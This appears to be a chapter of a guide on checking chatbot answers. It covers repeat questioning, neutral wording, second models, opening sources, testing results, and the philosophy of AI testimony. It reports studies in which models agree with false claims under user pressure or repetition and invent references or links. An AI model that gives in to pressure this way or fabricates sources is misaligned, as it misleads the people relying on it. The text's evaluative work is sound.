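To find the error, a reader would have had to ask which dates each number covered. Redoing the sum would have given her 12,210 again, and might have made her trust it more. Rereading her question would not have helped, since nothing was wrong with it. The wrong answer was also close enough to the right one that few people would have found it surprising.

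Some chatbots can pass arithmetic to a separate program, which makes the sums about as reliable as a calculator's. But the model still chooses what to add or subtract, and the program would have produced 12,210 from the same two figures.

### A "calculator for words"

People have used the comparison with calculators to recommend language models as well as to warn about them. In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*, the software developer Willison (2023) suggested the comparison as a way to avoid false answers. He thought that many people mistakenly used a model as a search engine. He argued that a model is too small to store every fact in its training text exactly, but is very good at working on text. He therefore advised people who need an answer based on particular facts to paste those facts into the question and have the model summarise them, extract figures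 from them or answer from them.

This makes the model's task more like a calculator's, because the user supplies the inputs and can compare the result with them, but it doesn't make the model as reliable as a calculator. Willison himself had found that two early search chatbots, Bing and Bard, added invented details to text that should have come entirely from their search results.

Andy Baio pointed out to Willison that a calculator always gives the same result for the same input, while a model's reply changes a little each time. Willison accepted this as a flaw in comparing the two. Consistency matters less than it seems for judging whether an answer is true, since a model could give the same wrong birthday every time. Variation can even help, because it may reveal that the model was guessing.

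Anthony Bucci raised a more serious objection, which Willison quotes in an update to the post. A calculator has a well-defined set of uses and responds to key presses in well-understood ways, whereas people can use a chatbot for anything and its behavior is not well understood.

Bucci's point explains why someone who has seen a calculator multiply correctly a thousand times has good reason to trust the next multiplication, even of numbers she has never tried. Seeing a chatbot name a thousand capitals correctly, however, tells her very little about whether it will give the right date for a parish council meeting. A chatbot can decline to answer, much as a calculator displays an error message if the user divides by zero, but the SimpleQA results show that it often answers when it shouldn't.

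The comparison still holds for the method of reasoning. A surprising result from any device has several possible causes, and the user should suspect each in proportion to how often it occurs. Those frequencies vary by device and, for a chatbot, also by subject.

### Reports that clash with what one knows

The philosopher David Hume argued in "Of Miracles", a chapter of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. A reader can apply this test to an ordinary claim by comparing how unlikely the claim is with how unlikely the source is to report it falsely.

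A model's yes makes a claim more likely true than false only if the likelihood ratio is higher than the odds against the claim. A claim with a 1% chance of being true has odds of 99 to 1 against it. The model that is right 90% of the time has a ratio of only 9, which is far too low. A model would have to be right 99% of the time for its yes to make the claim as likely true as false.

Richard Price, the minister who had Bayes's work published after his death, objected in 1767 that people rightly believe improbable reports every day. Any particular lottery result is very unlikely, yet readers believe it when a newspaper prints it. Price was right about the lottery for the same reason as in the birthday example. A newspaper that misprinted the winning number could have printed any of thousands of others, so it is very unlikely to print this one unless it won. Hume's test still works if the reader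 uses the chance that the source would make this particular false claim, which can be far smaller than the chance that it would make some error.

When a language model says that a famous scientist had a secret criminal conviction, the reader needs much better evidence than when it gives an odd middle name or an unexpected year of birth. Nothing makes a particular mistake about the name or year likely. But a rumour, confusion with someone of the same name, or the way the user asked could each make a false claim about a conviction more likely.

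Hume also described an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost because he had never been anywhere cold enough to see water freeze. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, since he needed strong testimony to accept something outside all his experience. Someone who weighs evidence properly can therefore still be wrong, as the prince was about ice, but she knows that more evidence from sources that didn't copy from one another would change her mind. Hume allowed that enough agreement among writers of all nations could establish even eight days of darkness over the whole earth.

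Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, describes a failure to notice such a clash in his essay "Your Strength as a Rationalist" (2007). Someone in an online chatroom asked for advice about a friend with chest pains. The friend had called an ambulance, but the paramedics had told him it was nothing and left, and now the pain was getting worse. This puzzled Yudkowsky, who believed that ambulance crews always take such patients to hospital. Then he remembered that doctors had often been calm about symptoms that alarmed him, and decided that the paramedics must have known what they were doing. The explanation felt a little forced. The person later reported that the friend had made the story up.

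Yudkowsky concluded that a reasoner's strength is being "more confused by fiction than by reality". Someone who can explain a false story as easily as a true one can't tell them apart. Yudkowsky's puzzlement had been evidence that either the story or his beliefs about ambulances were wrong, but he had explained it away.

The risk is greater with a chatbot, because its answer often comes with an explanation. A reader who is puzzled to learn that a medicine is unsafe with cheese may read a fluent paragraph about enzymes and stop doubting before she has weighed the claim. The claim can be true, since some older antidepressants do react dangerously with aged cheese. But a model could write an equally fluent paragraph about a medicine for which it is false, so the explanation should not settle her doubts.

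You can't tell from being puzzled whether the answer or your own belief is wrong. The prince was as puzzled by true reports of ice as Yudkowsky was by a false report about an ambulance. Puzzlement is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it, but it is a reason to go through the possible causes.

### Why people miss wrong results

All this assumes the reader notices the contradiction. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested how often people do. They gave students an on-screen calculator that displayed wrong results for certain problems. Earlier researchers had used rigged calculators to study how much people who are good with numbers defer to the machine.

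The first experiment had 240 students, and for half of them the calculator added 15% to the results of two problems. One problem was 1994 minus 1942, in some versions presented as the age of a grandmother, and the calculator displayed 60 instead of 52. In the second experiment, with 120 students, it added 120%, so the grandmother's age came out as 114. It also gave the wrong sign for one multiplication and added 3 to the result of another. LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious if they retyped the calculation or gave the right answer despite the display.

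| Calculation | Correct result | Displayed result | Students who showed suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

The totals vary because the table leaves out students who didn't use the calculator for that problem. At the end of the first experiment, only 4 of the 120 students with the rigged calculator mentioned suspecting it. In the second, 47 of 120 did.

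The third experiment offered 122 students a chance to win a gift card if they did well. They scored higher on the other mathematics questions than the earlier students, but were no more suspicious of the calculator overall. In this group, 53 of 96 users (55%) reacted to the subtraction and 28 of 94 (30%) to the division. (The paper prints 38.30% for the division, which does not match its count.) Carelessness therefore doesn't seem to explain the results.

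Students with better number skills were more likely to notice the errors in all three experiments. Wording the problem as a real situation made no clear difference in the first experiment but helped in the other two, where the errors were much larger. For example, 114 is easier to recognize as wrong when it is a grandmother's age than when it is a bare number.

The students were right that calculators almost never fail. But a surprising result should at least have made them check their typing, and most of those who saw 60 didn't. They probably weren't surprised, because they had no estimate to compare the result with. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating it.

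In these experiments, students at two American universities each got at most four wrong results, so the percentages don't apply to chatbots, but the reason people miss errors probably does. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own.

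A reader can guard against both by writing down a rough expectation before she reads the answer. She can also convert a total that is hard to judge on its own into a more familiar figure, such as an amount per person. If an answer puts yearly library spending in a town of 20,000 people at £40 million, that is £2,000 per person, which is clearly too much.

### Errors that agree with the reader

Many people check an answer only when it surprises them, so they miss errors that fit what they already believe.

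Suppose a reader asks for confirmation of 200 beliefs, 20 of them false, from the model that tends to agree with leading questions. At the rates above, it answers yes to 171 of the true beliefs and 12 of the false ones, and no to 9 true beliefs and 8 false ones. If she looks up only the 17 beliefs that got a no, she corrects 8 false ones. She keeps the other 12 false beliefs and now thinks they have independent support.

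Neutral questions would only partly help. If a reader who is wrong 10% of the time and a model that is wrong 20% of the time err independently, both are wrong on only 2% of yes-or-no questions. Checking every contradiction would catch 18 of the model's 20 errors in every 100 answers. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because models pick up popular misconceptions from their training text, and a reader who shares a misconception will see no contradiction to check.

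Readers miss some errors because they have no firm belief to compare them with. In Full Fact's audit, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Anyone who follows British news would spot that. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly support payment for asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025, according to TRT Haber. Hardly anyone outside the field would notice this, because both figures look reasonable.

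An error may also match a reader's general attitude. The Open Data Institute, a research organisation, ran a test of more than 22,000 questions about British public services, according to the Computer Weekly article. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrongly answered that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. A parent who expects officials to make everything difficult might well believe that. In its separate test of claims circulating online, Full Fact found that a model presented a fake council poster as official. Someone who already thought the poster looked genuine would have had no reason to check.

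Checking only surprises also distorts a reader's view of how good the model is. Suppose she thinks a model is equally likely to be right 95% of the time on a subject or only half the time. If its answer agrees with a belief she is 90% sure of, her estimate of the chance that it is the more accurate kind should rise to 63%. If its answer contradicts that belief, her estimate should fall to 22%. Both changes are reasonable if her confidence is justified, but if her belief is false, she trusts the model less for giving the right answer. Over many questions, she may end up preferring a chatbot that makes the same mistakes she does.

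People who notice fewer errors in AI answers do tend to trust AI more. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that one in nine daily users say they have never encountered a hallucination. Among people who use AI to find facts, 35% of those who seldom or never encounter hallucinations rate their trust in chatbots at 6 or more out of 10, compared with 21% of those who encounter them often. Some of the trusting users may ask easier questions or use better models. But even if only 1% of answers were wrong, and errors were independent, someone who asked one question a day would have just a 3% chance of going a year without a wrong answer. Many of those who report no errors have probably received wrong answers and believed them.

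It is therefore better to decide what to check by how much harm a wrong answer could do. A voter who asks when to register usually has no expectation about the deadline, so a wrong date won't surprise her. In an example seen by NPR, someone asked Claude how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, and it gave deadlines for registering online and by post that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on them could have missed the chance to register, when looking up the right dates would have taken a minute.

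A rough calculation is often enough to decide whether to check an answer. If an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and acting on a wrong answer would cost £200, the average loss from not checking is £20. Checking is therefore worth a few minutes, whether or not the answer looks odd. To estimate the error rate for her own kind of question, the reader should not pick out surprising answers, but can look up a few chosen at random, including ones she already believes.

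## Checking an answer

A reader can check an answer in seconds by asking the question again, rewording it so that it doesn't suggest an answer, or putting it to another model. These checks can expose a bad answer, but they only compare models' outputs with one another, so they miss errors that the models share. Opening the source or testing the result directly takes longer but can catch those errors too.

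### Ask again in a new chat

A model that is guessing tends to change its answer from one attempt to the next. The second attempt should be in a new chat, because in the old one the model continues text that includes its first answer.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, turned this idea into a measurement. The software asks a model the same question ten times and sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. In the simplest version, the semantic entropy is

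$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where *p* with the subscript *i* is the share of answers in group *i*. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If they split five to five, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30.

One question was about the function of STARD10, a protein that carries lipids (fats) within cells. Llama 2 gave four different answers, linking the protein to a growth pathway, cell movement, the formation of egg and sperm cells, and the breakdown of fats in the liver. Any one of these would have looked plausible alone, but the differences between them suggest that the model was guessing.

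Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A version based only on wording, not meaning, scored 0.69. The method sometimes raises false alarms. When some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the software treated them as different, although the dates are compatible.

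Asking for a long answer again is less useful, because the new version may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by splitting biographies into single claims and writing questions about each one. A reader can do the same with the one claim she needs to check.

Asking a model the same question again does not expose an error it makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that models repeated in all of 15 further attempts from errors that varied. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones, which is no better than chance. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. As models improve, asking again may therefore catch a smaller share of their errors.

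*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from 53 people on a graduate computing course, who asked models difficult questions, repeating each one 50 times. For most four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those highly consistent answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is an older model that doesn't reason before it answers, and the answer key may have contained some errors. But in a smaller test, 36% of the highly consistent answers from the newer Claude Opus 4.7 were wrong too.

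When a question has only four options, a model can easily repeat a wrong choice. Agreement between repeated answers is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers, because two guesses are unlikely to match. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for academic references without web search and made each request three times. Of the references that a model gave only once, 28.6% matched a real publication, compared with 88.9% of those it gave two or three times. The method probably exaggerates the difference, because a real paper with a garbled title could fail to match both the publication databases and the model's other answers.

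Asking a model the same question two or three times is usually enough to expose guesses. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model answers 60 correctly, makes the same error every time on 20, and guesses on the other 20. If the reader discards every answer that changes, 80 remain, and 60 of those, or 75%, are right. A tenth attempt would not raise that figure, because the repeated errors would remain. The consistency safeguard in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues had the same limit.

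### Ask without suggesting an answer

A reader who thinks a deadline is 31 March should ask "What is the deadline?" and not "The deadline is 31 March, isn't it?" RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* gives the example of a nonexistent scene in the film *Good Will Hunting* that mentions Adolf Hitler. Most chatbots say there is no such scene when someone simply asks, but with a nudge from the user, many then agree that it exists and invent the details. In a 2026 Stuff article, one of the researchers writes that Claude resisted this pressure best, followed fairly closely by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind.

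Repeating a false statement can have a similar effect. In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, described by Financial Express, University of Arizona researchers gave seven models 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated some up to 50 times in the same chat. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 at first but later accepted 18. In 34 of the 100 sequences, it alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement.

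Newer models did far better under repetition, with GPT-3.5 affirming false statements 12.3% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 0.08%. Both models are old, so these rates don't apply to current chatbots. The models were more likely to affirm false claims about obscure subjects, where readers are also less likely to notice the error. When the researchers showed four of the models their bad responses in new chats, the models corrected every one, which is another reason to start a new chat.

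The way a reader words a belief can also affect the answer. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) gave 18 small open models about 66,000 false statements in 19 styles. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive styles. Hesitant statements and reports of someone else's belief, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London", were among the least persuasive. Larger models generally followed the false statements less, so the effect may be weaker in commercial chatbots. Still, a reader who has to mention a belief would do better to attribute it to someone else than to state it as fact.

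Du and colleagues tested whether a model had accepted a false statement by asking it about the true claim and the false one separately. A reader can do the same to check a deadline, for example, by asking in one chat whether it is in March and in another whether it is in April. If the model says yes both times, neither answer is evidence of the date.

Under sustained pressure, models may drop even very well-known facts. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) challenged eight models available in October 2025 and their eight successors from February 2026 on basic facts, without offering any evidence about those facts. In some conversations, they got a model to agree that it and the user were friends and that friends trust each other. Models including Gemini and DeepSeek then accepted the claim that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Some newer models resisted longer,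 but no fact was completely safe. The researchers were looking for conversations that would change a model's answer, so their results show that this can happen but don't measure how often it does.

Persistent persuasion can make a model's answers much less accurate. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered only 27% of the questions in a broad multiple-choice test correctly when the researchers kept arguing for wrong answers. They also warn that models may resist valid corrections, so a model that keeps its answer when challenged isn't necessarily right.

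Neutral wording can't prevent an error that the model would make however the question was worded. The question still needs the details that determine the answer, such as the country, year and type of application. If the user leaves those out to sound neutral, the model may fill them in itself, as the models in the Geronimo example did.

### Ask a second model

Checking an answer with a second model is most useful when that model tends to make different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by Hugging Face, to measure how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Ding made the same comparison for GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 science questions.

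| Models compared | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs among 71 models on HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Pairs among 349 models on Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 14 (71%) | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 27% |

The last three rows are based on very few questions, and the result for Opus could be due to chance. The first two rows are based on thousands of questions, and in both, almost every pair of models agreed on wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

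Models learn from much of the same text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions. If they search the web, they may also open the same page. Choosing a second model from another company helps a little, because Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors. But they also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies, so the two best chatbots may be less independent than two mediocre ones.

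A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, an answer that both give is 98% likely to be right. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that they then choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 70 and both give the same wrong answer on 6:

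$$\frac{70}{70+6} \approx 92\%$$

The second model's agreement still lowers the chance of an error from 20% to 8%, but an independent model's agreement would have lowered it to 2%. The agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 3 instead of 12, so treating the two models as independent makes the evidence look four times as strong as it is.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but voting often failed to select its answer. Someone with access to a strong model is therefore better off using its answer than a majority vote that includes several weaker models.

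A second model does better on questions with many possible answers. Tan, Sun and colleagues found that when the model Qwen2.5-14B made the same error every time, Llama 3.1 70B also made that error consistently in only 9.6% of cases. This figure can't be compared with those in the table because it includes questions that Llama answered correctly, but it suggests that a second model can catch many of the errors that repetition misses. In Naser's study, 16.5% of the titles given by only one model matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more.

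The reader should give the second model the original question instead of asking it to approve the first model's answer. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it made the same errors itself. Disagreement is often more informative than agreement, because if two models give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong and the reader knows she needs a source.

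### Open the source

A link or reference is useful only if the source exists and supports the claim. Models without web search often cite sources that don't exist. In Naser's test of 69,557 references, the share without a close match in three academic databases ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With looser matching, the range was 9% to 24%, because many of the unmatched references were probably real papers with some details wrong. Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5 under both standards. Every model invented more references when asked for recent work than for classic work.

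The title is the best part of a reference to search for. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports earlier findings that when models cite real papers, they are most accurate on the title and least accurate on the DOI, a code that links to the paper's permanent web address.

A working DOI can mislead a reader who doesn't check where it leads. Mallett (2025), in *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*, describes a test at Deakin University in which ChatGPT wrote six literature reviews on mental health. Of its 176 references, 35 were invented and only 77 were real and free of errors. ChatGPT supplied DOIs for most of the invented references, and 64% of those DOIs led to real papers on unrelated topics.

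Experts miss invented references too. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero scanned submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found 50 with at least one invented reference that peer reviewers had not flagged. Lawyers have also cited invented cases in court filings.

Web search reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested 53,090 links from ten systems, mostly from 2025. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links did not work. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. This second range is approximate because the archive is incomplete.

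Giving more links did not make them more reliable. "Deep research" tools, which search many pages and write a long report, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research tool gave the most links, about 113 per question, and had the highest rate of invented ones. In another test, Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that checks links and let them correct their answers. This brought the share of dead links below 1% for all three, but the program can't check whether a page supports the claim.

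Many cited pages don't fully support the claims they are cited for. *DeepTRACE* (September 2025) found that deep research tools had a citation accuracy of between 40% and 80%. The AI startup Oumi later examined Google's AI Overviews, the answers that appear above search results, and found that about nine in ten were accurate. But The Decoder reports that for 56% of the correct answers written with Gemini 3, the linked pages did not fully support the information. The figure was 37% for Gemini 2, although its answers were less accurate.

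An answer with links may not come entirely from the linked pages. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared individual claims in chatbots' answers with the pages the chatbots had found. Some claims came from the cited pages, some from search results that the chatbot never cited, and others from what the model had learned in training. A link at the end of a paragraph may therefore support only some of its sentences.

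A model can also cite a real source for something it made up. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a research tool that gave a procedure for a Google cloud service and cited Google's official documentation. The page was real, but it contained neither the procedure nor the commands. In another example, the tool attributed statistics to an OECD report that didn't support them, although it had found the figures in other documents. A claim that is missing from its cited source may therefore still be true, and is worth checking elsewhere.

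The quickest way to check a claim against a long page is to search for the number or name in the claim, then read the surrounding sentences for the date, place and definition. This shows whether the model reported the source correctly, but not whether the source is right.

### Test the result itself

Some answers are easy to check even if they were hard to find. If a chatbot gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, a reader can confirm the answer by multiplying them. The reader does not need to know how often the chatbot makes mistakes, or whether it calculated the factors, reproduced them from its training data or guessed.

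In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. Anyone can run that check without trusting OpenAI or the model. OpenAI warns that the results without a formal proof could contain errors, so a mathematician still has to read those arguments line by line.

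Lean checks a proof of the formal statement, which may not match the claim in English. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone wrote "odd numbers" instead of "primes" in the formal version, Lean would accept a very short proof, because every even number above 2 is the sum of 1 and another odd number. A person who understands the subject therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the English claim, which is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

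Computer code offers a weaker version of the same protection. Running a program shows what it does with the inputs the reader tries, but not with others. A program that counts the days between two dates may work for several examples and fail when the period includes 29 February. The best tests use cases with known answers, including unusual ones.

Redoing a sum catches mistakes in the arithmetic but not in the figures that went into it, as with Gemini's total for small-boat arrivals.

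A reader can often make an answer easier to test by asking for it in a different form, though no calculation can show who won an election or what a witness said. For example, she can ask for each figure, its date and the formula instead of a total. If the answer summarizes a rule, she can ask for the exact sentence and search for it in the official text.

### One claim through all five checks

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot with web search about the rigged-calculator experiments by LaCour and colleagues. The reader wants to know what percentage of students noticed the wrong division result when they had a chance to win a gift card. The chatbot answers 38.3% and links to the paper.

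She asks again in a new chat and gets the same number, 38.3%. A random guess would probably have changed, so the model likely has a source for the number. Her question was already neutral, but she expected "about 40%", so she is careful not to mention that, and the answer stays the same.

A second company's chatbot also answers 38.3%. This makes it less likely that the first chatbot misread the paper. It is only weak evidence that the paper is right, because both chatbots probably took the number from it.

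She then opens the link. The paper exists, describes the experiment and prints 38.30%. Many readers would reasonably stop there. But the paper also gives the count, which is 28 of the 94 students who used the calculator for that problem:

$$\frac{28}{94} \approx 29.8\%$$

The claim has passed four checks and failed the fifth. The model reported its source accurately, but the source's count and percentage don't match. The arithmetic doesn't show which number is the misprint. Since 36 out of 94 is 38.30% to two decimal places, the percentage could be right and the count wrong. Only the original data or the researchers could confirm which number is correct.

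Whether she should write to them depends on what she needs the figure for. If she only wants to say that most students missed the error, both versions support that claim and she doesn't need to write. If she is combining the results of several studies, the difference of more than eight percentage points could matter.

### When a check is not worth the trouble

The average loss from not checking overstates what a check can save, because no check catches every error. A check is worthwhile if

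$$P(\text{answer wrong}) \times P(\text{check catches the error}) \times \text{loss} > \text{cost of check}$$

Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a five-minute check would catch 60% of errors. If the reader values those five minutes at £1.25, the check is worth doing when acting on a wrong answer would cost her more than about £21. Asking the AI the same question again takes less time, so it is worthwhile for smaller stakes, but it catches fewer errors.

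Checking a chatbot's answer sometimes takes longer than finding the answer without one. If a voter knows where her election office publishes its deadlines, asking a chatbot first only adds a step, because she will have to open that page anyway. A chatbot saves time if it finds a page that she would have struggled to find herself. Checking everything in a deep research report can use up the time the report was meant to save. At one minute per link, 113 links would take nearly two hours. It makes more sense for a reader to choose the few claims she intends to use and check those properly.

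Many answers are only leads, and a false lead often does little harm. A chatbot may suggest a search term, the title of a half-remembered film or a book on Roman roads. If the book doesn't exist, the reader can find that out in a minute from the library catalogue. Even if a quarter of the suggested books were invented, the list could still save an afternoon of searching. A wrong guess about the cause of a computer fault often does little harm too, if the reader can try the fix and undo it.

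An AI answer used as a lead can cause harm once someone acts on it in a way they can't reverse. Financial Express reports that three hikers used Gemini to plan a climb of Mount Shasta in California and that, according to the county sheriff, Gemini advised them to take much less food and water than they needed. They expected the climb to take eight hours, but they reached the summit at seven in the evening, tried to descend in the dark and spent the night in a canyon before rescuers reached them. It isn't clear how much of the trouble came from Gemini's advice and how much from the hikers' own mistakes. They could have checked the advice with a ranger in a few minutes before they set out, while they could still pack more water.

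## Whether an AI answer can stand as testimony, in argument and in court

Someone who believes a false AI answer may harm only herself, but if she passes it on, other people may rely on it too, often without knowing it came from a machine.

Suppose a woman whose father has lung cancer asks a chatbot which mutation the drug sotorasib targets. The chatbot correctly answers KRAS G12C but gives no source, and she posts the answer to an online group for patients' families. Philosophers disagree about whether she learned this from a kind of speaker, learned it from a kind of instrument, or did not learn it at all. The group's members have a more practical problem because they have only her post to go by.

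### No one behind the words

The essayist TsviBT argues in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* that a model's text has none of the accountability that comes with a person's public claims. A person who asserts something in public risks some of her reputation. Other people keep track of how often she is right, and may trust her on mathematics but not on how to handle a quarrel. They make allowances if she said a claim was a guess. They can also ask her what she meant and how she knows, and they expect her to correct herself if she was wrong.

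Being able to question people matters most when several reports seem to agree. In one of the essay's examples, David is deciding whether to shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both rely on Eve, David has only one source, and he can find that out by asking them. Readers can't see such connections in a model's text, so unsourced claims can pass for a consensus. If three members of the patients' group each ask a chatbot about sotorasib and post the answer as their own, it will look as if three people know the answer.

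On this view, the chatbot has not testified to the daughter, even if its answer is correct. She can testify to the group, but only if she can vouch for the claim. TsviBT thinks she should never post the model's text as though someone had written it. If the text contains something surprising, she doesn't know it well enough to post until she has investigated it, and by then she could write something better herself.

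The advice against posting uninvestigated claims about a cancer drug is hard to dispute, but the claim that an informed person could always write something better is much weaker. Someone who has compared a model's paragraph with the drug's official label may have nothing to add, particularly if she is writing in her second language, and she can answer for that paragraph as fully as for one of her own. She can also tell the group how she produced it and what she checked, which removes most of the pretence that the essay objects to. TsviBT would still say that the text isn't her testimony, even if models had minds, but she has checked the claim and is ready to answer questions about it, which is what the group needs from a witness.

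### Can a machine be a testifier?

Most philosophers of testimony also reserve the term for persons. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces part of this tradition to the historian Steven Shapin, who showed that science in seventeenth-century England relied on the word of gentlemen. People thought that gentlemen, unlike merchants and labourers, had no money worries that might tempt them to lie.

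Freiman finds three assumptions behind the modern view of testimony. A testifier intends to tell someone something, others can judge her as a rational and responsible person, and they can trust her in a sense that allows for betrayal. People can also rely on a bridge, but it doesn't betray them if it fails. Freiman thinks a chatbot meets none of these three requirements.

That doesn't make its answers worthless. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls a recorded announcement at a railway station "fake testimony", but she accepts that a passenger who learns the voice is automatic still has reason to believe the train time. The passenger's reason is that the railway has a timetable and a system for announcing it. The daughter needs a comparable reason to believe the chatbot, and she could have one even though there is no speaker.

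Freiman had already argued, in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024), that neither of the usual categories fits. Theories of testimony assume a human speaker, while theories of instruments deal with signs and indicators, such as the position of a needle, and not with sentences. He therefore proposes a new category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions:

- The output states a proposition, or the hearer can infer one from it.
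- An AI generates the output and an algorithm delivers it, with no other human directly involved.
- Receiving it feels to the hearer much as it would if a person had said it, which is a matter of degree.

The second condition excludes a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach its pads. It also excludes a phone that reads out a text message from Freiman's brother, because the brother is the one testifying. The chatbot's answer about sotorasib meets all three conditions.

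Freiman's definition of how someone gains knowledge this way makes knowledge far too easy to get, because it adds only that the proposition must be true and doesn't require the AI to be reliable. Under this definition, the daughter would know which mutation the drug targets even if the same model would have answered G12D on its next attempt. The term "AI-testimony" is therefore more useful for naming a kind of source than for deciding whether to believe one.

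Freiman thinks responsibility for the machine's errors belongs to the people and institutions behind it, not to the machine itself, but he leaves open how to divide that responsibility among them. Philosophers call this the problem of "many hands". If the chatbot had answered G12D, the developers, the people who rated its answers in training and the writers of a muddled web page might all have contributed. The patients' group could trace the daughter but none of these people.

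*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 thesis from Virginia Tech, calls Freiman's approach the "Revisionary Stance", because it revises concepts designed for people, or invents new ones, to suit AI. Whether to call an AI answer "testimony" is partly a choice about language, and the daughter's justification for believing the answer would be the same either way.

### Reading the answer as an instrument

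People can learn the temperature from a thermometer even though it doesn't intend to tell them anything. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) applies Ernest Sosa's account of instrument-based beliefs to chatbots. On Sosa's account, the instrument must be reliable in the situation at hand, and the user must have a reason to assume that it is, such as having seen it work repeatedly or having heard from others that it does.

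By this standard, the daughter is justified if the chatbot is reliable about approved cancer drugs and she has some reason to think so. A published test of the same model on similar questions might be reason enough, as might the experience of a nurse who has checked many of its answers, but having used it for recipes would not be.

Freiman and Boaz Miller have objected that Sosa's standard is impossible to meet, because no instrument is perfectly accurate. A clock that shows six seconds past 1:55 is always off by some fraction of a second. Iizuka replies that people who look at the clock believe only that it is about 1:55, and the clock is reliable enough for that. Users of instruments interpret readings rather than take them at face value.

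Iizuka therefore classifies beliefs by how the recipient treats the source. A person treats a chatbot as a testifier when taking its answer at face value, and as an instrument when interpreting the answer. People also interpret each other's statements this way, as when they add ten minutes to a friend's estimate of when he will arrive.

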